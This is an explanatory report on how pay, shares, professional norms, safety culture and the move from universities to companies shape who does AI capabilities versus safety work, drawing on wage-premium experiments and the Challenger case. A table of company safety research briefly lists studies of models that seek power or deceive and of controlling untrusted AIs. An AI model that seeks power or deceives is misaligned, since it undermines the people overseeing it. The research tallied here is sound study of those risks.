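# How career incentives and the labour market shape who builds AI capabilities

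## How pay and job prospects can steer AI researchers

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, according to *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases from the research group Epoch AI. These companies are known as frontier labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Perhaps a few thousand people have the skills to train and improve such systems, and they choose among jobs that differ greatly in pay, security and purpose. Their choices affect how fast AI systems become more capable and how much effort goes into keeping them safe.

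### Capabilities work and safety work

Capabilities work is research and engineering meant mainly to make AI systems more able. Capabilities staff design models, gather and filter the text and images that models learn from, keep thousands of chips running together for months, and train existing models further to write code or use other software. Most work at frontier labs and other technology companies, and some work at universities. Safety work is research, testing and engineering meant mainly to make AI systems controllable, honest or less likely to cause serious harm. Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities before release, study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and build tools to monitor what a model does. Many work at frontier labs, and the rest work at nonprofits, universities and government institutes.

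Many lab employees work on neither capabilities nor safety. Epoch AI, which archives job postings, found that sales and related roles had become the largest category of openings at two of the labs. Within a year, their share rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. These figures cover vacancies, not existing staff, but they are a reason not to treat a company's growth as growth in capabilities work. Counts of safety staff are even rougher. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

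Any such count depends on who qualifies, which is not clear-cut. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the one they prefer. Engineers train a second model on those comparisons to predict which answers people will like, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get models to do what people intend. OpenAI then used it to build InstructGPT. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a commentary written soon after the release, pointed out that people with no interest in safety should care about the method because it let a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) perform as well as one with 175 billion.

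ChatGPT used the same method, and safety researchers have argued ever since about whether early work on the method did more to make models controllable or to bring money and competitors into the field. Defenders of that work say other companies would have adopted the method anyway, or would have got nearly as far by training models to imitate good answers. Critics doubt that imitation alone would have produced a chatbot people wanted to pay for. The answer depends on what would have happened without the early work, which nobody can observe.

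*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls gains in general ability that result from safety research "capabilities externalities" and proposes that safety researchers try to avoid them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) sets a similar standard, counting research as safety progress only if it improves safety relative to general ability. Much work inside companies would fail that test or be hard to assess with it. Companies also have a motive to apply the safety label loosely. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes firms that report safety measures which rise with general ability and present the rise as responsible development. Having "safety" or "alignment" in a job title is therefore fairly weak evidence about the effect of a person's work, though it is some evidence about what they work on.

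### Where incentives act

Pay and job prospects can influence people's careers when they enter the field, change jobs, or decide whether to stay.

When entering the field, students and scientists from other disciplines decide whether to work on AI and which skills to learn. Their decisions depend on expected pay and on whether junior jobs, grants and visas are available. Economists use the term "labour market shock" for a sudden change in hiring, funding or the right to work that alters which jobs are available. A shock can redirect people who never compared salaries, because only one job was open to them. These early choices are slow to reverse, since someone who has spent four years learning to speed up training runs has experience that is most valuable to capabilities teams.

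A person who already has the skills faces a compensation gradient, the difference in total pay between jobs that the same person could take. If capabilities staff earn more on average than safety staff, part of that gap may reflect differences in experience, so a safety researcher might gain much less by switching than the averages suggest. At the top of the market the difference can be very large, as Meta's recruiting in 2025 showed. Some people will nonetheless accept less money for work they believe in, or demand more for work they dislike. Economists call either adjustment a compensating differential.

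AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares, which can discourage researchers from leaving. Shares vest, meaning that they become the employee's own, on a schedule over several years, and an employee who leaves early usually forfeits any that have not vested. At a private company, even vested shares may be hard to sell until the company arranges a tender offer, a sale in which staff can turn them into cash. Contracts can also discourage leaving. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was holding some researchers to clauses that barred them from joining a rival for six to twelve months, a long absence in a field that changes quickly.

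High pay can draw people into capabilities work and later make it easier for them to leave. A graduate may take a capabilities job for the salary at 25 and, by 32, be rich enough to take a poorly paid safety job or resign on principle. Pay figures alone are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

### Sorting and adaptation

Suppose a survey finds that 80 of 100 engineers at one company are calm about the risks of what they build, compared with 50 of 100 similar engineers elsewhere. (The numbers are invented.) One explanation is sorting, in which people with different values end up in different jobs. In that case, the 80 were calm before they applied, and most of the worried engineers turned the company down or soon quit. Another is adaptation, in which people's beliefs or values change after they take a job. In that case, the company hired an ordinary group, 50 of them calm, and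 another 30 became calm while working there. Sorting, adaptation, or any mixture of the two would produce the same survey result.

If sorting explains the pattern, better-paid safety jobs or a more worried group of applicants would change who works where, and so what the workforce believes. If adaptation explains it, a company could recruit deeply worried people and find them reassured within a few years, so hiring for values would protect less than it appears to.

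Comparing new staff with long-serving staff does not show whether the job changes people's views. Veterans may seem less worried because they changed their minds, because their worried colleagues left, or because the company attracted a different sort of person in its early years. To find out, a researcher would have to question the same people before and after they took the job and keep following those who left. Nobody appears to have published such a study of a frontier lab. A change of mind would not always mean that the job had distorted someone's judgement, since insiders see things that outsiders do not and may learn good reasons to worry less.

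### An occupation without a licence

When an employer presses a surgeon or a civil engineer to cut corners, at least one other body also has power over that person's career. Sociologists usually reserve the word "profession" for occupations that have won some control over their own field of work. In a 1988 book, Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, gave an influential account of how they win it. *The system of professions*, a later review with the same title as the book, explains that in Abbott's account professions compete for jurisdiction over kinds of problem, and one may take work from another, as psychotherapists did from the clergy. For Abbott, the mark of a profession is abstract knowledge, which lets its members solve new problems and take over new areas of work.

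AI engineering does rather well by that test. Its practitioners apply the same techniques to translation, chemistry and law, and the review describes computer scientists already doing work that once belonged to librarians. But AI engineers lack the means by which older professions govern their members. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) contrasts the field with medicine, where doctors can lose their licence to practise, the law requires a professional standard of care, and patients can sue for negligence. The ACM and the IEEE, the main associations for computing and electronics, can expel members, but those members can go on working as before. The paper also cites a study in which the ACM's code of ethics had little effect on the daily decisions of software engineers and students.

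State licensing boards oversee civil engineers in the United States, but an attempt to bring software engineers into the same system largely failed. The national council that writes the licensing examinations introduced one for software engineering in 2013. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) attributes the failure to low interest outside Texas, broad exemptions within Texas and weak enforcement. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that anyone can practise software engineering without a licence, and asks on whom a society could then impose its ethical rules.

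In practice, it is mostly employers who influence what AI researchers build, through their policies and their choice of whom to promote. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) argues that a developer who refuses a harmful task achieves little if the company can give it to someone else, whereas a single profession with one binding code would leave the company with nobody else to ask. This applies better to a junior programmer than to a researcher whom several companies are bidding for, since the size of the bids suggests that the researcher is hard to replace. A licence would also help only if practitioners agreed on what it forbade. Unlike doctors, who share the aim of restoring health, AI researchers disagree about whether building more capable systems is dangerous at all.

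### Leaving and speaking up

Without a professional body behind them, employees who object to what their company does have two main options. They can leave, or they can stay and try to change things by complaint, argument or petition. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He applied the terms to customers and citizens as well as employees, and used loyalty to explain why some people stay and argue when they could leave.

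Pay affects both whether employees leave and whether they speak up. An employee with a large block of unvested shares loses them by resigning, and may also keep quiet for fear of dismissal. A rival's offer eases both concerns. But it also makes leaving easy, and Hirschman warned that the members who care most about quality may then go first, leaving behind those who complain less. Jan Leike, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and publicly criticised OpenAI on leaving for favouring "shiny products", according to Fortune. OpenAI lost an internal critic and Anthropic gained a safety researcher, so the move's net effect on safety is hard to judge.

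Companies can give employees a formal say through voting stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, describes a special class of voting stock that employees other than the founders are to receive. The votes cover only "certain limited matters", and a company of the seven founders holds 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally.

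### Safety culture and the Challenger launch

Safety culture means the shared habits that decide whether people in an organisation report dangers and whether the reports change what it does. Outsiders cannot observe habits directly, but they can look for four signs:

1. the resources of safety teams, in staff, money and computing power, compared with those of the teams that build the models;
2. the power of safety teams to delay a release, and whether managers with a launch date to meet can overrule them;
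3. whether staff can object without penalty, such as dismissal or lost shares;
4. whether objections change decisions.

Headcounts are the easiest of these measures to publish and probably the least informative. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of research into industrial disasters to warn about organisations that treat risk management as an end in itself, whether or not it reduces risk. The paper also describes how incentives shift effort from safety towards functionality, because people tend to see safety work as adding cost and delay.

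The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-studied case of a strong procedure that failed. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA that cold weather could stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the joints between booster segments. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the company's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C). The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew members.

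The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the archives that people at NASA had followed the rules, despite expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken them. Engineers could examine the shuttle's O-rings only after a flight. When they found damage, they reviewed the evidence, made a fix and formally accepted the remaining risk, and the shuttle flew again and returned. Each review used the previous one's result as its standard, so the amount of trouble NASA would tolerate in the joint grew greatly between 1977 and 1986 without anyone deciding to tolerate so much. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and told Times Higher Education that conduct outsiders would see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation."

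Production pressure contributed to the decision to launch Challenger. The launch schedule had slipped several times, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how this reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had once had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 those who urged caution had to show that it was unsafe. The Morton Thiokol engineers could not, because they had few data from cold launches. Those who authorised the flight sincerely believed in it, so this is a case of adaptation, of a kind that involves no change in anyone's values. Judged by the four signs, the engineers were able to object and did so through the proper channel, but they had no power to delay the launch and their objection changed nothing.

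Barkett and colleagues argue that frontier labs have also reached the point where the burden of proof falls on those who want to hold a model back. They recommend giving safety teams the power to halt a release without being overruled by the managers under pressure to ship, and requiring written replies to every formal objection. Their evidence that labs have reached this point is mostly an analogy with three organisations whose failures ended in famous disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift happens but not how often it ends badly. They also do not measure pay, though it gives AI company employees a personal financial reason to release on time that a NASA engineer on a government salary lacked. A researcher whose savings are mostly in the employer's shares stands to gain when a release goes out on schedule.

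## Experiments on pay for work seen as immoral

Part of what AI companies pay could be a compensating differential, or extra pay for work that some researchers think dangerous or wrong. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that opera singers and dancers earned "exorbitant rewards" because the public looked down on their trade, and he expected their pay to fall if opinion changed, since more people would then apply. Robert Frank found in 1996 that professions and firms with a poor reputation for social responsibility paid more. But such jobs may also pay more because they are unpleasant in other ways, and Frank did not measure how much individual workers minded. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, since published in the Review of Economics and Statistics, tried to address both problems with wage records, a survey and two experiments.

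### The model

In their model, a worker accepts a job if

w − c − θM ≥ u

where w is the wage, c the cost of the effort, and u the value of the worker's best alternative (the outside option). M is how immoral the job seems and θ is how much this particular worker minds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that effort costs nothing, the outside option is worth 100, and θ is spread evenly from 0 to 5 across the workforce. A job with nothing immoral about it attracts everyone at a wage of 100. If M is 10, a wage of 125 attracts only the half of workers whose θ is 2.5 or less. The employer pays 25 extra and gets staff whose average θ is 1.25, half the workforce average of 2.5. Both the wage premium and the sorting arise because the people who mind the work most stay away. To attract three quarters of the workforce, the employer would have to pay 137.5, and the average θ of its staff would rise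 to about 1.9.

Everyone in the job receives the premium, including people who do not mind the work and would have done it for 100. Its size depends on how strongly the last worker the employer needs objects to the work, not on the average objection. If 60% of workers barely minded and the employer needed only half of all workers, the wage would stay close to 100 however strongly the other 40% objected.

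### Wages in Switzerland

Schneider and colleagues asked people in Switzerland to rate industries from very moral to very immoral, then compared the ratings with hourly wages in the national labour force survey for 2010 to 2016. They first chose 20 industries themselves and had 177 students rate them. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 14.8% more (95% confidence interval 6.7% to 22.9%), after adjusting for workers' age, education and experience, among other things. In case they had picked convenient examples, they repeated the exercise with 50 industries, ten chosen by assistants who did not know the research question and 40 drawn at random. The premium was 7.4% using ratings from 45 students and 9.1% using ratings from 303 people broadly representative of the Swiss public.

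All three estimates are statistically significant, but the first falls to a little under 8% when larger industries are given more weight. The estimates are also only correlations. The first list of immoral industries included banking and lending, which may pay well for reasons unrelated to morals. The wage records contain no information about workers' own values, so they cannot show whether workers sort into industries based on those values.

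### A labour market in a laboratory

The researchers set up small labour markets in a Zurich laboratory in 2017, with 240 participants, to vary only the morality of the work. They first measured each participant's moral concern, θ, with a dice game. Each participant saw a die roll and reported the number to another person. Higher reports earned more money, but a false report, if believed, left the other person with nothing and removed one child's malaria treatment from a donation to UNICEF. The researchers classed the 66 people who lied for gain as having low moral concern. Nearly all the rest told the truth throughout.

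Participants then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for work advising a stranger who had to choose among ten options. Nine of the options each gave the stranger one Swiss franc (about a dollar) and paid for a malaria treatment. The tenth gave nothing and cancelled a treatment. In 12 of the markets, the job was to recommend one of the good options, which the stranger would probably have picked anyway. In the other 28, the job was to recommend the bad option, on a form stating that it would save the most children. Participants named the wage they wanted, and a computer hired the cheapest. After each round, everyone could see the photographs and earnings of those who had worked.

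Almost nobody ever refused the neutral job. For the immoral job, low-concern participants asked for work in 90.6% of rounds and high-concern participants in 61.6%, and the low-concern group's employment rate was 27 percentage points higher. About a fifth of the high-concern group never asked for work, although they could have requested up to 50 francs a round. The immoral job paid on average 2.58 francs more than the neutral one, whose wage settled near 2.90. The gap grew over the rounds, even though those who stayed out could see others earning the money.

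Participants played the dice game before they saw the job, so adapting to the job cannot explain why the low-concern group did more of the immoral work. This is the experiment's main advantage over any survey of people already in a job. One weakness is that the researchers did not commit to an analysis in advance. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Brun, Schneider and Weber, 2020), the experiment's entry in a public registry of trials, dates from three years after the experiment ended.

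The dice game also predicted which real employers people would consider. Several days before the laboratory sessions, 237 of the participants had rated their willingness to work in 20 industries and for 26 well-known firms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated willingness of high-concern participants was about 0.13 lower than that of the others for Marlboro, the cigarette brand, and about 0.08 higher for the Red Cross. These were stated preferences about hypothetical jobs, but people who did more of the immoral work in the laboratory had also said they were more willing to work in industries with bad reputations.

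### When someone else will do the job anyway

Refusing the job in the 2017 experiment could prevent harm, because a stranger received no bad advice if the job stayed vacant. High-concern participants may have stayed out for that reason, or because they did not want to do such work themselves. If the work would be done anyway, someone who wants to prevent harm should take the job and do it as harmlessly as possible, while someone who dislikes being involved should still refuse.

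The researchers therefore fixed total employment in a second experiment, which they ran with 354 people in 2023 after registering their hypotheses and analysis. Each market had exactly four jobs a round, and computer-controlled workers filled any that people would not do for 15 francs. In the immoral version, the worker chose a false statement about gun deaths to show to Americans and moved 0.60 francs in donations from Everytown, a gun safety group, to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which opposes gun regulation. The worker could reduce this to 0.40 francs by giving up 0.20, but the computer-controlled workers never did. In the moral version, the worker chose a true statement and moved 0.40 francs from the NRA to Everytown, and could increase this to 0.60 by giving up 0.20.

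High-concern participants asked for the immoral job in 79.4% of rounds, compared with 96.8% for the low-concern group, and requested higher wages when they did. Anyone who cared only about consequences should have found the moral and immoral jobs equally attractive, since both offered the same chance to improve the outcome at the same price. The low-concern group's employment rate was 21.5 percentage points higher. In the last five rounds, the immoral job paid 0.95 francs, 1.59 times as much as the moral one. One participant walked out and gave up the earnings, knowing that this would not change the donations.

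Despite their aversion, most high-concern participants were still willing to do the work most of the time. The experiment does not establish whether people disliked doing the work or disliked being seen doing it, because their photographs were again on display.

The moral job paid about the same as neutral work, and high-concern people were not especially likely to take it, so its effects were not the opposite of the immoral job's.

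Workers showed more voluntary good behaviour in the immoral job than in the moral one, although the researchers had also expected less of it there because the workforce was less scrupulous. Workers paid the 0.20 francs to reduce harm in about 34% of immoral jobs, but to increase the benefit in only about 17% of moral ones. Schneider and colleagues offer three tentative explanations: people earning more may find generosity easier to afford, people who have taken a dubious job may want to make up for it, and people in a worthy job may feel they have already done their share. The first has some support, because the gap shrinks from 17 points to 10 and is no longer statistically significant when the comparison allows for wages. Within each kind of job, high-concern workers still behaved better than low-concern ones. A company that attracts less scrupulous people will therefore not necessarily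 get less care from its staff than a worthier employer does.

### Is high pay in AI a moral premium?

The participants in Zurich largely agreed about what was immoral, and only 11.6% thought it ethical to move money from Everytown to the NRA. AI researchers have no such agreement about capabilities work, and many think it does good. For those who do, θM is negative, meaning they value the job's purpose and would accept less money to do it. If a frontier lab needs 500 people and 600 qualified researchers like the work, it need not pay a moral premium, even if thousands of others find the work abhorrent. A scarcity of skilled people could also explain high pay, and probably explains Meta's huge offers in 2025 better than a moral premium does.

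Salary data cannot separate the two explanations, but experiments on individual preferences could. In *Workplace Hostility*, Collis and Van Effenterre (2025) gave 2,048 recent graduates and alumni of a public university a series of choices between jobs, and found they would give up 12% to 36% of their wage to avoid a hostile workplace. A similar experiment could offer AI researchers the same engineering job at the same kind of company, on either a capabilities team or a safety team. The answers would show how much each researcher minds capabilities work, though the market premium would still depend on how many people companies need.

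A company's reputation can also reverse the sorting by attracting workers who value responsibility. IZA World of Labor's *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?* explains that these workers will choose the more responsible of two employers at equal pay, so the other must offer more. Nyborg and Zhang's *Is Corporate Social Responsibility Associated with Lower Wages?* (2013) found that Norwegian firms with better reputations for responsibility paid less. In a study that Columbia Business School describes, workers asked for 44% less for the same position after learning about the employer's social responsibility. These results differ from the Zurich experiment, where workers did not accept less pay for moral work, but a few minutes of moving donations may not inspire people as a career can.

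A frontier lab with a safety mission may therefore attract people whom the simple model would keep out of the industry. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described moving from a grant-making organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, despite serious worries about AI. Such a move is good for safety only if the mission is more than a recruiting pitch. Because workers sort by how moral an employer seems, a company gains from looking responsible whether or not it is, which gives it another reason to use the safety label loosely. Recruits who worry about AI are also still subject to ordinary incentives. Carlsmith accepted shares in Anthropic while acknowledging "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives", and a commenter on the piece objected that someone who evaluates a model should not stand to lose money by finding it unsafe.

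### "If I don't, someone worse will"

Some people who worry about AI still defend taking a capabilities job. They argue that the company will fill the post anyway, probably with someone who cares less about safety, so accepting it adds little to the speed of AI development and gives them a chance to make it safer. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises against working at any frontier lab, identifies three assumptions in this argument: the person is no better at advancing capabilities than the replacement, would make a real difference to safety, and has no better way to help from outside. By design, all three were close to true in the 2023 experiment, so there was little reason to refuse the job based on consequences alone.

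Real hiring differs from these experiments. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career advice nonprofit, argues that a job offer is evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. Fast hiring and high salaries also suggest that companies are short of talent, so one more recruit means more work gets done.

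Standard economics implies that other workers replace only some of the people who refuse a job. When ten people withdraw from a market, the wage rises, which attracts some replacements but also leads employers to hire fewer people. If workers and employers respond equally strongly to the wage, employment falls by about five people. In the 2017 experiment, where firms hired fewer people at higher wages, the immoral markets filled fewer than four jobs a round, while the neutral markets filled nearly six.

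The model also gives reason to question how much worse the replacement would be. In the invented example above, suppose the number of posts is fixed and a researcher with a θ of 4 takes the job for the sake of safety. The person who drops out is the most reluctant employee, with a θ of 2.5, rather than a typical one, with a θ of 1.25. Real hiring will not follow this pattern exactly, because companies choose partly on skill, but comparing oneself with the average employee exaggerates the gain.

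The argument is weakest for researchers who get large offers because few people can do their work. It is stronger if pay is high because many qualified people are holding back on moral grounds, since a somewhat higher wage will then attract a substitute.

Its defenders can still argue that people inside a company can influence it. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that too many AI developers don't want to slow down, and that only a competitive frontier company can take certain steps to reduce risk. If so, one company's restraint would achieve little, and its safety measures could matter more. That is a good reason to take a safety job at such a company, but a weaker reason to take a capabilities job there, unless the benefit of keeping the company at the frontier outweighs the harm of speeding up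 AI development.

Critics answer that insiders rarely change a company's direction. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* points out that many safety-minded staff left OpenAI, and argues that those who stay must limit their objections to keep their positions. As a counterexample, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments, though these did not address how fast the company builds more capable models. Insiders may also adapt to the company and lose the caution that justified their joining. 80,000 Hours considers some jobs at frontier labs among the best available for reducing risk, but advises readers to treat the hope of changing a company's culture as a bonus, not a main reason for joining.

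## The move of AI researchers from universities to companies

Many potential recruits to frontier labs are doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or professors at universities. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported this in Science in 2023, and found that companies' hiring of AI professors had grown eightfold since 2006. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Ahmed and Thompson worked, they concluded that industry was taking the lead in basic AI research, which had long been the work of universities.

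### Who has moved since

The share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into industry fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. The number entering industry rose only from 280 to 288, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges talk of a "brain drain".

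That conclusion holds at most for first jobs. The figures cover a few hundred people a year, and they don't distinguish graduates who stay at a university because they prefer academic research from those who stay because companies are hiring fewer beginners. Computing as a whole has not seen a similar shift. The Computing Research Association (CRA), whose survey is the source of Stanford HAI's figures, found that 60.4% of new computing PhDs went into industry in 2020 and 61.4% in 2025.

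The best evidence on people further into their careers comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched people who had published AI papers to US payroll records and followed 42,000 of them over two decades. The share working in industry, defined as any employer other than a university or college (including hospitals), rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of academics leaving each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s, and about 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

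Those records stop in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and the evidence on professors' moves since then is mostly news reports. *AI Speeds Up Science and Hollows Out Universities* (Ifanr, 2026), an article in Chinese, cites a rough count by The Atlantic of more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. Not all of them do capabilities work. In July 2026, minutes after winning his field's most prestigious award, the University of Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, 2026). The large datasets don't record which kind of work people moved to.

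### Pay or computing power

The gap between industry and university pay has widened greatly for the highest earners. Akcigit and colleagues found that a researcher at the 99th percentile in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, after adjusting for inflation. Pay for the equivalent academic rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap is much smaller for most researchers. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 at universities, while women averaged about $113,000 and $77,000.

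Because the two groups differ, the researchers also compared academics who left for industry with academics who changed universities, to account for the raise people tend to get when they change jobs. Three years later, those who had gone to industry earned 63% more relative to the others. Among scientists in all fields, the premium was 23%.

The effect of computing power on these moves is harder to isolate. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves as companies train it with more data and chips. Akcigit and colleagues found that after that, the rate at which academics under 40 left for large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6%. They suggest that the established companies had the data and hardware the new methods needed, but those companies could also pay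 more. Some of the rise may also come from Google changing category, because a firm had to be at least 20 years old to count as established, and Google, founded in 1998, reached that age in 2018.

Academics often name computing power as a reason for leaving universities. *Top US Professors Leave in Numbers for OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Giants* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, quotes Joey Gonzalez of the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that anyone with access to a company's research resources would find it very hard to go back to working with graduate students on limited equipment. He expected most colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there. In *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (The News International, 2026), the dean of Stanford's business school cited computing power, data and the prospect of the labs' shares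 going public.

Researchers who say they left universities for computing power may be understating the role of money, since better equipment is a more respectable reason for a scientist to leave. A better test would be for a government to greatly expand its computing service for universities while salaries stayed the same. If departures then slowed, that would show that computing power itself draws researchers to companies. Canada's national service has room to expand, since it has recently met only about a fifth of academic demand for the chips most used in AI.

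### What scientists will pay to publish

Universities pay less than companies, but they offer researchers the freedom to choose their research and publish it. Economists call the value that researchers place on this freedom a "taste for science". Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, set out to measure this value in money.

Comparing the salaries of different scientists would misstate how freedom to publish affects pay, because the ablest tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong scientist can earn $100,000 in a job that allows publishing or $125,000 in one that forbids it, while a weaker scientist can earn $60,000 or $75,000. If only the strong scientist takes the job that allows publishing, the one who publishes earns $25,000 more, even though both were offered less to publish. Stern avoided this problem by surveying biologists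 who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had several job offers, and comparing the offers each person received. Firms that did not allow publishing offered 25% more on average. The result held when Stern excluded offers from universities, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same person, and the sample was small.

Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked PhD scientists how much extra pay they would need to give up publishing in an otherwise identical job. Their 2014 paper, *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, emphasised how much the required premium varied. Some scientists would accept no pay cut for the right to publish.

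These findings predict that a company that restricts publication, as Google DeepMind has done, will have to pay more to keep researchers who value publishing, and that those who value it most will leave. Secrecy plays the same role here as immorality does in the model of immoral work. A frontier lab could easily afford the extra pay, which would be about a quarter of salary if AI researchers resemble biologists in the 1990s. The best-paid AI researchers at companies earn five times as much as the best-paid academics. The loss of researchers who value publishing could matter more, but its effect on safety is uncertain, because they may want credit for their discoveries rather than outside checks on them.

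Publishing also helps researchers get hired. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to a leading AI conference between 2017 and 2020. They compared authors whose papers the conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected despite similar reviews. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. (The six include Alphabet and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic.)

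Researchers publish much less after moving to companies. Five years after the move, those at the six companies had cut their output by 57% relative to researchers who took tenure-track university posts. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that this results in about 1,050 fewer public AI papers a year. They warn that this estimate is too high if researchers publish more than usual in the hope of being recruited, because their output would then have fallen somewhat anyway. Akcigit and colleagues found a 64% fall in papers after three years and a more than sixfold increase in patents.

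Researchers disagree about whether the remaining papers are worse. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six companies produced a greater number of highly cited AI papers, but fewer highly cited papers in the rest of computer science.

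### Which safety research companies publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large public archive of research papers, and kept papers that appeared on a company's site or had a first author from one of the companies. They read titles and abstracts to assign each paper to the single topic that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices. The count corrects an earlier version that missed relevant papers because of a coding error.

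| Topic | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences, even where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what the numbers inside a model represent | 19 |
| Robustness | Make models behave well on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 |
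| Power-seeking tendencies | Find out whether models seek power, and inhibit it | 3 |
| Honest AI | Get models to report accurately what they believe | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge or skills from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of deception or similar faults in order to study them | 1 |
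| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model can do even if its aims are bad | 0 |

The largest topic includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is the one where safety work and capabilities work are hardest to tell apart. Delaney and colleagues asked whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. RLHF does well on this test because it makes a chatbot less likely to offend and more helpful. They judged that three topics with few or no papers were unlikely to become much more attractive to companies: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought progress on these might be slow without money or effort from governments, charities or universities.

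The count misses safety research that companies keep private, whether to protect a commercial advantage or to avoid helping attackers. It also has no matching count of university papers for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from commercial motives and how much from what researchers everywhere found promising. Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and founders out of their forecast, which is a large omission if people who worry about AI choose employers partly by mission. The count is also more than two years old, and Anthropic, for example, has since published more on model organisms.

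Still, if companies do neglect some safety topics, universities are the obvious place to study them. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this argument about questions too speculative or long-term to appeal to shareholders. But the people best able to study these questions are among the ones that companies most want to hire.

### Does very high pay harm science?

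Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in the Nature article *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* that enormous pay offers draw researchers out of universities, which reduces both curiosity-driven research and criticism from people the companies do not employ. They also argue that the offers rest on a myth of the lone genius. Papers by larger teams have more impact on average, and achievements such as the detection of gravitational waves took hundreds or thousands of people. Sanders and Schneier want universities to raise pay for graduate students and postdocs, limit the growth of pay for star professors, and compete by offering intellectual freedom.

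The evidence on teams is the weaker part of this case. Large teams do influential work, but that does not show that one exceptional member adds little, and Google DeepMind, one of the institutions Sanders and Schneier admire, is known for high salaries. Their point about independence is stronger. Tiku reports similar worries about three economics professors whom Google and Anthropic have hired since May 2026 to study the effects of AI on jobs, and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. The proposal to pay junior researchers more is also well targeted, since young, highly cited scholars are the most likely to leave. The higher pay would still fall far short of a frontier lab's offer, but it would not need to match one to keep researchers who have a taste for science.

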